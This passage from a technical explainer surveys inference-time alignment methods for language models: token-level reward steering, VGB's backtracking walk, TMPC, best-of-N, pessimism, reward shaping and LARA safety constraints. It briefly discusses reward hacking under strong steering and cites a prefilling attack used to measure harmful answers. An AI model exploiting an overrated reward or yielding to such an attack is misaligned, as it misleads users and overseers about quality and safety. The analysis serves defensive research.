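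p(a | s) · π_r(a | s)^(1/β).

One run of each model scores the whole vocabulary. Xu and colleagues report that GenARM matches DPO and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model can steer a 70-billion-parameter base model.

GenARM also proves that π_r can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect preferences. But this theorem concerns the formula for whole responses, while the sampling rule rescales the probabilities at every token, and the two can give different probabilities. In the example with β = 1, if A has a single completion, a perfectly trained π_r gives the three responses probabilities in proportion to their tilts of 1, 1 and 9, so A has probability 1/11 and B has 10/11. The GenARM decoder then starts with B 71 percent of the time, instead of the correct 56 percent. If A instead has eight completions, each with a tilt of 1, π_r gives A probability 8/18,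 and the decoder starts with B only 24 percent of the time, though the correct figure is still 56 percent. These errors arise because π_r doesn't account for how likely the base model is to write each completion.

Later papers keep the same form of reward. GenARM can combine several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by multiplying in one reward model per goal. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the approach to users with different priorities. PARM trains one reward model for all the goals and combines parts of its parameters according to how much weight the user gives each goal.

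Comparing an aligned model with the model it started from gives a token score without the counting problem. If the aligned model is the exact KL-regularised optimum, the next-token rule implies that

π(a | s) / p(a | s) = V(sa) / V(s).

In the example, B's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.556, a ratio of 5/1.8, or about 2.78. Two sets of next-token probabilities are therefore enough to compute the exact value function, without sampling any completions.

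*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) computes this ratio from a DPO model and the instruction-tuned model it started from. At each step, the decoder discards tokens whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of the top token's, then picks the remaining token with the highest ratio. The filter is necessary because a very rare token can have a huge ratio by chance. In the example, the decoder always picks B and then the better completion, so it favours reward more strongly than the KL-regularised optimum does.

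The method had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of six datasets and four models. On OLMo 2, an existing family of open models, a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred it to greedy decoding from the DPO model in 71.5 percent of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2 percent at 13 billion. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one of the datasets, it won only 44 percent of comparisons against the same baseline.

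In a study by Berdoz and colleagues, 40 human raters preferred the method to greedy DPO decoding 58.7 percent of the time and to best-of-2 73.5 percent of the time. The raters made 502 judgements across four baselines. If each baseline had about 125, the margin of error on the first figure is about nine points, so the advantage over greedy decoding could be very small. Results were mixed with models trained by PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The method also needs both versions of the model, which many developers don't release.

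### Scoring segments instead of tokens

A reward model may score a full clause accurately but not a fragment such as "The recipe needs two". Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, therefore score only segments that are likely to be complete in meaning. They end a segment when the base model's uncertainty about the next token passes a threshold. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

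The base model samples a segment, and an ordinary reward model scores the response up to that point. The decoder accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp((r(s) − τ) / β)),

where s now includes the new segment and τ is a target reward that rises as the response gets longer. It always accepts a segment that meets the target. If the score is β below the target, it accepts 37 percent of the time, and otherwise it discards the segment and samples another. Nothing needs training except the reward model. The method comes close to the exact rule only if the reward of a prefix is close to β · log V(s), up to a constant.

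On HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 gave the responses an average score of 6.28 out of 10, compared with 5.82 for ARGS and 5.80 for best-of-N. Safety improved much less, with the rate of harmful answers to a set of harmful requests falling only from 100 to 93 percent.

All of these methods depend on the base model to propose good text. Lin and Zhang instead use the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the reward would change if a different token stood at a given position. When the base model is uncertain, their method inserts the token that the gradient favours and lets the base model continue. It repeats this several times and keeps the segment with the highest reward. (As printed, the selection formula has a minus sign that would favour the token expected to lower the reward most, so a builder should reverse it.)

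Lin and Zhang tested the method on harmful requests with an attack that writes the beginning of a compliant answer into the model's response. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 54.0 percent of requests without steering, 43.1 percent with ARGS, 35.6 percent with Cascade Reward Sampling, 34.3 percent with best-of-64 and 26.2 percent with the gradient method. In a separate comparison, replacing the gradient's tokens with ordinary samples raised the rate from 26.0 to 38.0 percent, so the gradient helped reduce harmful answers. On MMLU-Pro, the same change lowered accuracy only from 54.0 to 52.9 percent, compared with 44.1 percent without steering, so most of the gain in reasoning came from choosing among several segments.

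### Counting the cost

The compute each method needs depends mainly on how many times it runs a large network. The table gives the number of runs for a 128-token response. A generating run produces one token, and a scoring run evaluates a prefix or a full response. The figures for Cascade Reward Sampling are measured averages, and the others follow from the algorithms.

| Method | Generating runs | Scoring runs |
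|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 128 | 0 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | 128 | 1,280 |
| Controlled Decoding, token by token | 128 | 128 |
| Controlled Decoding, 6 blocks of 32 tokens at a time | 768 | 24 |
| Transfer Q, 10 candidates | about 81,400 | 1,280 |
| GenARM | 128 | 128 |
| Alignment-Aware Decoding | 128 | 128 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 833 | 39 |
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 |

ARGS has to run its reward model once for every candidate token because an ordinary reward model outputs a single number. A prefix scorer or a GenARM reward model scores every possible next token at once, so it needs only one run per position. Transfer Q uses by far the most computation because it generates ten completions at every position. Each completion is 127 tokens long at the first position, 126 at the second, and so on, for a total of 10 × 8,128 tokens.

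The number of runs is only a rough guide to time, because a computer can score several candidates in parallel and a reward model may be much smaller than the base model. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS with ten candidates took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues found that ARGS needed twice as many runs as best-of-20 but took about the same time (239 and 235 minutes for 100 responses).

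Cascade Reward Sampling took 76 minutes in the same test, about 68 percent less time than best-of-20. It used 873 runs, against 5,248 for ARGS. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARGS because it used 40 candidates per token. Khanov and colleagues had found little difference in quality between 10 and 40 candidates, and with 10, ARGS would have used 1,408 runs.

The saving also depends on the models and the task. Whole-response rejection sampling draws complete responses until one scores high enough. Li and colleagues measured 224 minutes for it, about three times as long as their own method. Lin and Zhang, using newer models on 100 HH-RLHF prompts, measured 100 minutes for whole-response rejection and 92 for Cascade Reward Sampling. Whole-response rejection scored higher on quality, 8.57 against 8.41, but gave more harmful answers under the attack on harmful requests, 47.1 percent against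 35.6. The gradient method was the slowest of these on the short HH-RLHF responses, at 252 minutes, but the fastest on MMLU-Pro, at 367 minutes against 528 for Cascade Reward Sampling and 1,293 for best-of-64.

A developer who streams text to users also needs to distinguish delay from total computation. In *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025) add a trainable reward channel to a frozen model, so the same network generates and scores text. Before each choice, the decoder explores a tree of possible continuations and follows the branch with the highest predicted reward. With four branches at each of three levels, they estimate a threefold delay, because all branches at a level run in parallel. But the tree contains 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 segments, and the decoder keeps only one before it looks ahead again. Even if it reuses part of the tree, computation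 grows far more than delay. Zhang and colleagues report a 79.7 percent win rate over greedy decoding.

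## How errors in value estimates grow with response length

The exact next-token rule needs the value V(s), the average tilt of the base model's completions, for every candidate prefix, but practical scorers only estimate it. A small error barely changes the probability of the next token, but a long response involves hundreds of choices, and errors in the same direction add up.

### What prefix scores save

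Without prefix scores, a decoder can only generate full responses and keep some of them. How many it must generate depends on coverage, the largest ratio of the target's probability to the base model's. Coverage can be measured over whole responses (sequence-level) or over single tokens after the same prefix (token-level). The token ratios multiply along a response, so if token-level coverage is 2, sequence-level coverage can reach 2^H for H tokens, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 tokens.

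Whole-response rejection sampling then needs about that many draws for each response it keeps. Other methods that score only finished responses can't do much better in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if sequence-level coverage can be as large as C, such methods need more than C/40 scorings in the worst case. With exact prefix scores, a decoder that accepts or rejects one token at a time needs about two draws per token, or 200 in all.

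### A 10 percent error that builds up

An example by Rohatgi and colleagues shows how accurate the value estimates must be to achieve this saving. The base model picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The target is the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable responses, so each token should be a or b, with probability 0.5 each. The true value of an acceptable prefix is the probability that the base model avoids c in the remaining tokens, which is 2/3 raised to the number of those tokens.

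Suppose the scorer is exact except that it inflates the value of every acceptable prefix ending in a by 10 percent. The decoder never picks c, whose score is 0, and picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. The last column below gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

| Length | Expected number of a's, target | Expected number of a's, steered | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
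|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

At 400 tokens, the shift is about one standard deviation, so it is hard to notice in a single response. At 10,000 tokens, it is almost five standard deviations, and the two distributions hardly overlap. A response with exactly 5,000 a's is about 85,000 times less likely than it should be. The shift grows in proportion to H but the standard deviation only in proportion to √H, so a relative error of ε seriously distorts the distribution once ε√H is well above 1.

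Every response in this example is still acceptable. The error distorts the mix of responses without lowering the reward, and a builder who needs only one acceptable answer wouldn't care. (The paper also gives a KL-regularised version, in which it states that the loss grows in proportion to the error. The proof omits the negative terms of the divergence. For small errors, the loss actually grows with the square of the error, though still in proportion to length.)

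The errors build up because the scores are inconsistent with each other. A prefix's true value is the average of the true values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Here, the scorer gives 1.1 times the true value after an a and exactly the true value after a b, and the weighted average of these scores is 1.05 times the prefix's true value. The decoder rescales the weights at every step, so each a multiplies the response's probability by 1.1/1.05, or 1.048, and each b multiplies it by 1/1.05, or 0.952.

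If every score equals the weighted average of the scores one token later, these factors cancel along the response. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total error then depends on the worst error in any score but not separately on length. The ratio of an aligned model's probabilities to its starting model's gives scores that meet this condition automatically, but sampling with them just reproduces the aligned model. If that model is slightly wrong at every token, the worst error in these scores can grow with length.

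### A score that arrives one token late

A scorer can also be useless for steering even if none of its scores is far off. Suppose the base model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. The KL-regularised optimum picks 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731, at every position. Now suppose the scorer gives each prefix the correct value for the prefix one token shorter. Its scores are off by at most a factor of 1.86, but it gives both possible next tokens the same score, so it can't steer the model toward 1.

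But the two candidate tokens follow the same prefix, so they always get the same score. The decoder therefore picks each with probability 0.5, as the base model does. The expected reward is 0.5 instead of 0.731, and the KL-regularised objective is 0.50 instead of 0.62.

Something similar can happen in text when a mistake becomes obvious only after the next word. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this with strings divided into groups of four or five binary tokens, where the last token of each group shows whether the choice just before it was right. Small networks learned to score the last token much sooner than the choice before it. If the scorer can't distinguish the right choice from the wrong one, a token-by-token decoder chooses correctly half the time, so it completes a string of eight groups correctly in one attempt in 256.

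### VGB: letting the decoder erase tokens

A late score contains information about the previous choice, even though it can't guide the current one. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, uses this information by sometimes erasing a token. It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to counting problems.

Picture all prefixes as a tree. The empty response is the root, each added token leads to a new branch, and the finished responses of H tokens are the leaves. Write V̂ for the estimated value. At prefix s, VGB chooses between these moves:

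- erase the last token, with weight V̂(s);
- add token a, with weight p(a | s) · V̂(sa), for each a in the vocabulary.

The algorithm divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities. At the root it can only add a token, and at a leaf it can only erase one. In the version the proof covers, it also stays where it is in half of the steps.

When the scores are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to V(s), so VGB is equally likely to add or erase. When the continuations score worse than the prefix, it is more likely to erase, which lets it correct earlier choices. In the late-score example, away from the ends of the response, it erases a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41.

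The leaves come out with the right probabilities because every link has the same weight in both directions. The link between s and sa can be given the weight p(sa) · V̂(sa), where p(sa) is the base model's probability of reaching sa. Multiplying all the move weights at s by p(s) gives the weights of the links at s, so VGB follows each link with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, such a walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A leaf has only one link, and if the builder uses the exact reward for finished responses, that link's weight is p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), which is the KL-regularised optimum before rescaling.

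Wrong scores inside the tree change how long VGB's walk takes but not the final proportions of the leaves. In the earlier example, the base model starts with A 80 percent of the time and with B 20 percent, and one of B's two completions has a tilt of 9. If the scorer puts B's value at 1 instead of 5, a token-by-token decoder produces the best response 18 percent of the time. VGB still gives that response its correct probability of 50 percent, because the leaf weights remain 0.8 for A's completions together and 0.1 and 0.9 for B's.

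### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that the reward of every finished response is exact and that every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB then needs a number of steps of order

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors, to bring the distribution over finished responses within a total variation distance δ of the target. Scores that are wrong by a factor of 2 multiply the running time by 16 but don't limit the final accuracy.

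But the walk may stop at an unfinished prefix. The theorem guarantees only a 1/(8(1 + ε)H) probability of a finished response, so the decoder may have to run about H times, for a total of order H³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk spend more time at the leaves reduces the total to order H². For 500 tokens, that is 250,000 steps before constants, compared with 500 for ordinary decoding. Each step also requires scores for the whole vocabulary, or a number of samples that depends on token-level coverage.

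VGB can't correct the reward itself. If a reward model misjudges finished responses, VGB samples accurately from the wrong target.

It is also hard to guarantee that every prefix score is accurate. Scorers usually learn by minimising squared error on the base model's own completions, which doesn't ensure a small relative error on the prefixes that matter. Suppose only one of the 2⁴⁰ binary strings of length 40 is acceptable. If a scorer outputs 0 for the first 20 tokens and exact values afterwards, its error never exceeds about one in a million. But it gives no guidance on the first half, so the decoder might have to try a million openings. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that neither a small average relative error under the base model nor a small mean squared error in β · log V̂ is enough.

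A second theorem replaces the worst-case condition with an average over the target distribution, requiring both V̂/V and V/V̂ to average at most 1 + ε at every position. Its guarantee is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, a response drawn from the target is at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times as likely under the target as under VGB. For 30 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is 57,600. The number of steps is of order H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, which is over ten trillion for the same values. The paper does not try to optimise these powers, but a builder can't rely on the theorem as it stands.

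Beam search keeps alternatives open with less computation, but it can fail even with exact values. Suppose a response has 20 binary tokens. A response that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Every response that starts with 1 earns 1/512. The expected reward is 1/1,024 after a first 0 and 1/512 after a first 1, so a beam of up to 512 prefixes eventually discards every prefix that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling responses in proportion to their base probability times their reward earns at least 1/3 on average.

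### How VGB performed

In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first finished response it reached. This saves time but can bias the output, so the theorems don't cover it.

The most detailed test used strings of balanced round and square brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which 80 percent of the brackets were square, then asked it to complete a prefix of 16 round ones. They trained a value function on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 responses from each decoder:

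| Decoder | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token by token | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

The momentum version switches less often between adding and erasing. Plain VGB was much more accurate than token-by-token sampling and kept the same variety, but it took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best candidate at each token was even more accurate but produced little variety. If a builder can check finished strings and needs only one correct answer, rerunning the token-by-token decoder until it succeeds takes fewer steps, about 29 on average.

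VGB's advantage is a better mix of answers. In a further test on 12 prefixes, every decoder could check finished strings. The error in where the opening brackets fell averaged 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-by-token sampling, and VGB had the lower error on all 12 prefixes. The momentum version was no better than token-by-token sampling. Whole-response rejection sampling gives exactly the right distribution and took about 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, so erasing tokens saved only about a third of the steps for strings this short.

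The results for code were weaker. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python test cases of up to 32 tokens, and the experiment compared the valid ones with the target distribution. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of list lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, a difference of about two standard errors. It made no clear difference to the types of objects in the lists or to the share of distinct answers. VGB was more accurate than token-by-token decoding when the value function used the average hidden state of all generated tokens, but not when it used only the hidden state of the last token.

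VGB can also work without a trained scorer when software can check a rule on unfinished text. In one task, the same Qwen model had to write a sentence without the letter "e". The usual method blocks any token that breaks the rule, which can force the model to misspell a word, as when it wrote "hamburgars". VGB can go back and choose different tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than the blocking method's over a wide range of settings.

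VGB can erase tokens, but choices in the tokenized bandit are irrevocable, so VGB has to finish its draft before the user sees any of it. It also has to score every finished draft it reaches. When the user's utility is unknown, it must use the current estimate of that utility, and its guarantee then applies to the estimate.

### Using longer actions

Another way to limit the build-up of errors is to make fewer choices. VGB's theorem allows each action to be a block of tokens. Longer blocks reduce the number of steps, but the base model is less likely to propose a good block.

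Suppose a response has 500 tokens and steering makes each token at most c times as likely. For blocks of b tokens, coverage can reach c^b per block. At that coverage, VGB generates about c^b · 500²/b tokens, ignoring constants. With c = 1.1, moving from single tokens to blocks of ten reduces this from 275,000 tokens to about 65,000. With c = 2, the same change raises it from 500,000 to 25.6 million. Longer blocks therefore suit gentle steering, though they may also suit stronger steering if the base model is already likely to write the good blocks.

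Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, make a similar argument without a theorem. Token-level steering has a horizon so long that it is hard to tell which choices led to a good result. Rewriting the whole response at every attempt leaves too many possible revisions to search. They propose working with passages instead. Model predictive control, from engineering, plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. The text version (TMPC) works as follows:

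1. The frozen model writes a first response.
2. The system divides it into passages, scores each one and stores those above a threshold in a small buffer.
3. The model receives the stored passages in its prompt and writes three new full responses.
4. The system scores the new passages and replaces weaker ones in the buffer with better ones.
5. After three rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of the ten full responses.

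For translation, the stored passages are pairs of source and target text, and for programming, they are pieces of code that pass some of the tests. The model rewrites the full response each time, so it can make the passages fit together, but it can also drop good ones. TMPC needs only prompts, finished text and a scorer, so it works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

All the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In translation of Chinese fiction, the scores on an automatic measure were:

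| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| Rewriting each sentence separately | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

Most of the improvement over the base model also appears when the model rewrites one sentence at a time. Choosing passages after the fact added 0.7 to 1.9 points. Best-of-60 scored below the base model in Russian and German, which suggests the reward model was unreliable for judging whole translations in those languages.

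In GPT-4 evaluations of long HH-RLHF responses, TMPC did better overall than best-of-20, although it generated half as many responses. TMPC's average reward was 4.36 after one round, 4.53 after two and 4.60 after three. Using a less accurate reward model reduced the three-round average to 4.33.

On MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems, TMPC solved 61 percent. TPO, which has the model criticise and revise its own answers, solved 48 percent after four rounds. TMPC guided its search with the same tests that were used to score its final answers, so the result applies only to programmers who already have tests.

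Wang and colleagues found that TMPC took 108 seconds to generate a long response, compared with 8 seconds for the base model, 363 for ARGS and 148 for four rounds of TPO. GenARM took 16 seconds but ran on a faster processor. TMPC can generate the three responses in each round in parallel, but it has to run the rounds one after another.

### When each remedy suits

Ordinary token-by-token steering is usually enough when responses are short and the scorer is fairly accurate. In the example with a, b and c, a 10 percent error shifts the number of a's by half a standard deviation at 100 tokens, and a 1 percent error does so only at 10,000. A builder can check the scorer for contradictions by comparing each prefix's score with the weighted average of the scores one token later. Large gaps that persist along a response are a warning, but a scorer can pass this test and still be wrong.

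VGB suits tasks that need a faithful mix of responses and have a reliable check on finished ones, such as generating varied test data under a strict format. Whole-response rejection sampling is an alternative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it needs at most e^(1/β) draws on average, whatever the length. For 500-token responses, that is an average of at most about 74,000 tokens at β = 0.2 and 11 million at β = 0.1, while VGB needs on the order of 250,000 steps even with good scores. VGB is therefore worth considering only for strong steering (small β), and only if the scores are accurate enough to keep (1 + ε)⁴ small.

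TMPC is more practical for long translations, documents and programs when the scorer can rate separate passages or tests and the user can wait. It has no guarantee and doesn't sample from the KL-regularised optimum, so it is a poor choice when the output must stay close to the base model's distribution. It also depends on the frozen model's ability to write good passages and use them in a new draft.

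## Choosing how strongly to steer

Even with an accurate decoder, someone has to choose how far the reward should move the output from the base model. This setting is 1/β in the KL-regularised objective, the reward weight w in ARGS, and N in best-of-N. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most log N, or 6.9 nats for N = 1,000.

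### Too little and too much

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates weak steering with a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user's reward is 1 for the left-leaning answer and 2 for the neutral one. With β = 1, the steered model still gives the left-leaning answer 77 percent of the time, because a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the neutral answer's odds by only 2.72.

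If the weight is too high, the text can become incoherent, and even the steering reward falls. Wang, Lin and colleagues call this over-steering. Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, is harder to notice because the steering reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. The team ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B, an open model, at weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 responses at each weight with the base model's. They saw no reward hacking at 0.5. At higher weights the average reward rose, but the share of responses that won or tied fell below 40 percent. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this.

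Steering too strongly towards a fixed reward model can lower quality because the reward model is usually least reliable on responses that the base model rarely writes. Stronger optimisation makes these responses more likely and favours those with inflated scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which over-optimising an imperfect reward must lower quality, and proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best setting.

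### Why best-of-N can get worse with more samples

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem for a single prompt. Each response has an unknown true reward r* and a score r̂ from the reward model, both between 0 and a maximum, taken here as 1. The error ε is the root mean square of r̂ − r* over the base model's responses. The loss is the expected true reward of a good target policy minus the system's.

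Coverage determines how much loss a given ε can cause. A large error on a response the base model rarely gives adds little to ε, but it can cause a large loss if the target policy gives that response often. Huang and colleagues mainly measure coverage by C, the average ratio of the target policy's probability to the base model's, weighted by the target policy, rather than by the largest ratio. No algorithm can guarantee a loss below √C · ε / 4, however much it computes (the proof requires C of at least 16).

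For best-of-N, the loss is at most of order

C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one.

A matching lower bound shows that the second term is real. The theorem as stated puts no upper limit on N, but a loss can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof gives the correct form: for every N there is a problem in which best-of-N loses at least

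0.39 · min(√N · ε, 1).

With ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.08 at N = 16, 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.39 at N = 400. It stops growing there, since 1/ε² = 400.

The proof constructs a different problem for each N, so it doesn't show that the loss on any one prompt follows √N. The problem for N = 100 and ε = 0.05 has three responses:

- a good one, with probability 0.5, true reward 1 and score 0.95;
- a useless one, with probability 0.495, true reward 0 and score 0;
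- a mediocre one, with probability 0.005, true reward 0.5 and score 1.

Keeping this problem fixed and changing N gives these averages:

| N | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Eight samples almost always include the good response and rarely include the mediocre one that scores highest. A thousand samples nearly always include the mediocre one, which is then selected for its score, so the whole gain in quality is lost even though the score is at its maximum.

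Knowing C and ε is not enough to choose an N that guarantees a loss close to the general limit. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there is a problem with small C in which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.001 that is 0.01, ten times the ε that the general limit allows. Best-of-N comes close to the general limit if the worst ratio is also small and N is about that ratio times log(1/ε).

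### Pessimism: limiting what a high score can do

In reinforcement learning, pessimism means treating uncertain rewards as lower than their estimates. Huang and colleagues apply it during decoding by replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. They choose the distribution π that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · (C_π − 1) / 2,

where C_π is the average coverage ratio of π itself. The reward model's average error on the responses drawn from π is at most √C_π · ε, so a penalty on C_π directly limits how far the scores can mislead.

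Under the best π, a response's probability grows linearly with its score above a threshold λ, not exponentially. The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from it as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average of max(r̂ − λ, 0) over these responses equals β.
3. Draw up to N more responses, and accept each with probability max(r̂ − λ, 0) / (1 − λ).
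4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one further draw from the base model.

In the example with three responses, β = 0.1 puts the threshold at about 0.75. The algorithm accepts the good response 80 percent of the time, always accepts the mediocre one and never accepts the useless one. Because the mediocre response is so rare, 98.8 percent of the final answers are good, and the average true reward is 0.99 for any large N. With β = 0.001, the mediocre response makes up 26 percent of answers and the true reward falls to 0.87. Drawing more samples no longer lowers the true reward, but a poorly chosen β still does.

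The guarantee is that the loss is at most of order

√C · ε + β · C + ε² / β,

once N exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithm. Setting β = ε/√C makes the total of order √C · ε, which matches the general limit. For C = 4 and ε = 0.05, that means β = 0.025 and about 40 draws before constants and logarithms, compared with up to e^(1/β) for rejection sampling from the KL-regularised optimum. Since a builder seldom knows C or ε, β requires tuning in practice.

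Huang and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers, including GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (harder problems). The table shows some of the percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model, with N = 8,192:

| Base model and task | Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −20.1 | +10.3 |
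| Mistral-7B, MATH | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM, 8 billion parameters | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and reduced accuracy with the strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the experiment used the best β but kept N fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N does about as well as pessimism when N is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks, where answers are either right or wrong. In that setting, the average and worst coverage ratios are equal for a target policy that picks evenly among correct answers, so their theory predicts that best-of-N will do well.

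*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the method is too conservative and rejects better responses that are only slightly unusual. It instead trains a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the scores of candidates that look atypical. On GSM8K, accuracy with this penalty kept improving as N grew, while accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

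### Shaping the reward as a Stackelberg game

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the provider of the reward model as the first player and the steered language model as the second. The provider knows a learned utility u but may pass on a different reward r. The problem is to choose r, with values between 0 and B, to maximise

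E[u(x, y)], where y comes from the KL-regularised optimum for r.

The best r is B for every response whose utility is above a threshold m(x) and 0 for those below it. The threshold equals the expected utility of the resulting distribution, and a bisection search finds it using samples from the base model. In practice, the method uses a smooth version, B · σ(α(u − m)), where α sets how sharply the reward rises.

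In the political example, replacing rewards of 1 and 2 with 0 and 3 raises the share of neutral answers from 23 to 69 percent and the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.0. Dividing β by three while keeping the original rewards has exactly the same effect. With more than two responses, shaping and reducing β differ, but the theorem's optimum depends on the cap B. For a given average KL divergence, the original reward with a suitable β gives the highest expected u, so any further benefit from shaping must come from the cap's protection against errors in u or from the approximations in real decoders.

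For Controlled Decoding, the developer does all the extra work before deployment: sampling ten responses to each training prompt, computing the threshold, reshaping the rewards and training the prefix scorer on the reshaped rewards. ARGS computes a threshold from its candidate tokens at each step, which adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response.

Shaping raised the average reward in all six comparisons with the unshaped methods, by 0.10 to 0.32 points, even though the unshaped methods already used the best weight found before over-steering or reward hacking set in. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses as good as or better than the unshaped ones in 59 to 75 percent of comparisons. Shaping also raised the scores from a reward model that had not guided the decoder, by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06 points in three tests. The comparisons leave out Controlled Decoding on Llama, which did not improve on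 the base model even without shaping.

### Setting a limit on harm

When helpfulness and safety conflict, a builder has to weigh one score against the other. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the weight from a limit on harm. With a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harmfulness, their method, LARA, starts from the problem

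maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

The solution is the usual KL-regularised optimum for the combined reward r − λc, where λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the harm score c. Raising λ never increases expected harm, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. Before deployment, the developer samples several base-model responses to each of a set of calibration prompts, scores them with the models for r and c, and runs this search. The decoder then uses r − λc as its reward.

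Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a safe answer (reward 1, cost 0) and a risky one (reward 2, cost 1). With β = 1 and no penalty for harm (λ = 0), the steered model gives the risky answer 73 percent of the time. If the limit on expected cost is τ = 0.2, the search returns λ = 2.39, which reduces the risky answer to 20 percent.

Chittepu and colleagues describe this calibration as exact for whole-response methods such as best-of-N and as a heuristic for token-level steering. But best-of-N doesn't sample from the KL-regularised optimum. In the example, best-of-4 gives the risky answer 94 percent of the time for any λ below 1 and 6 percent for any λ above 1. No value of λ gives 20 percent unless the decoder breaks ties at λ = 1 in a particular way. A builder should therefore check the limit using the decoder that will be deployed. The limit also applies only to the average over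 prompts, so a system can meet it and still be dangerous on some prompts.

The paper's guarantee for small calibration sets is too weak to use. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β = 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 2, one error term is about 82,000/√K, where K is the number of responses per prompt. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 670 billion responses per prompt.

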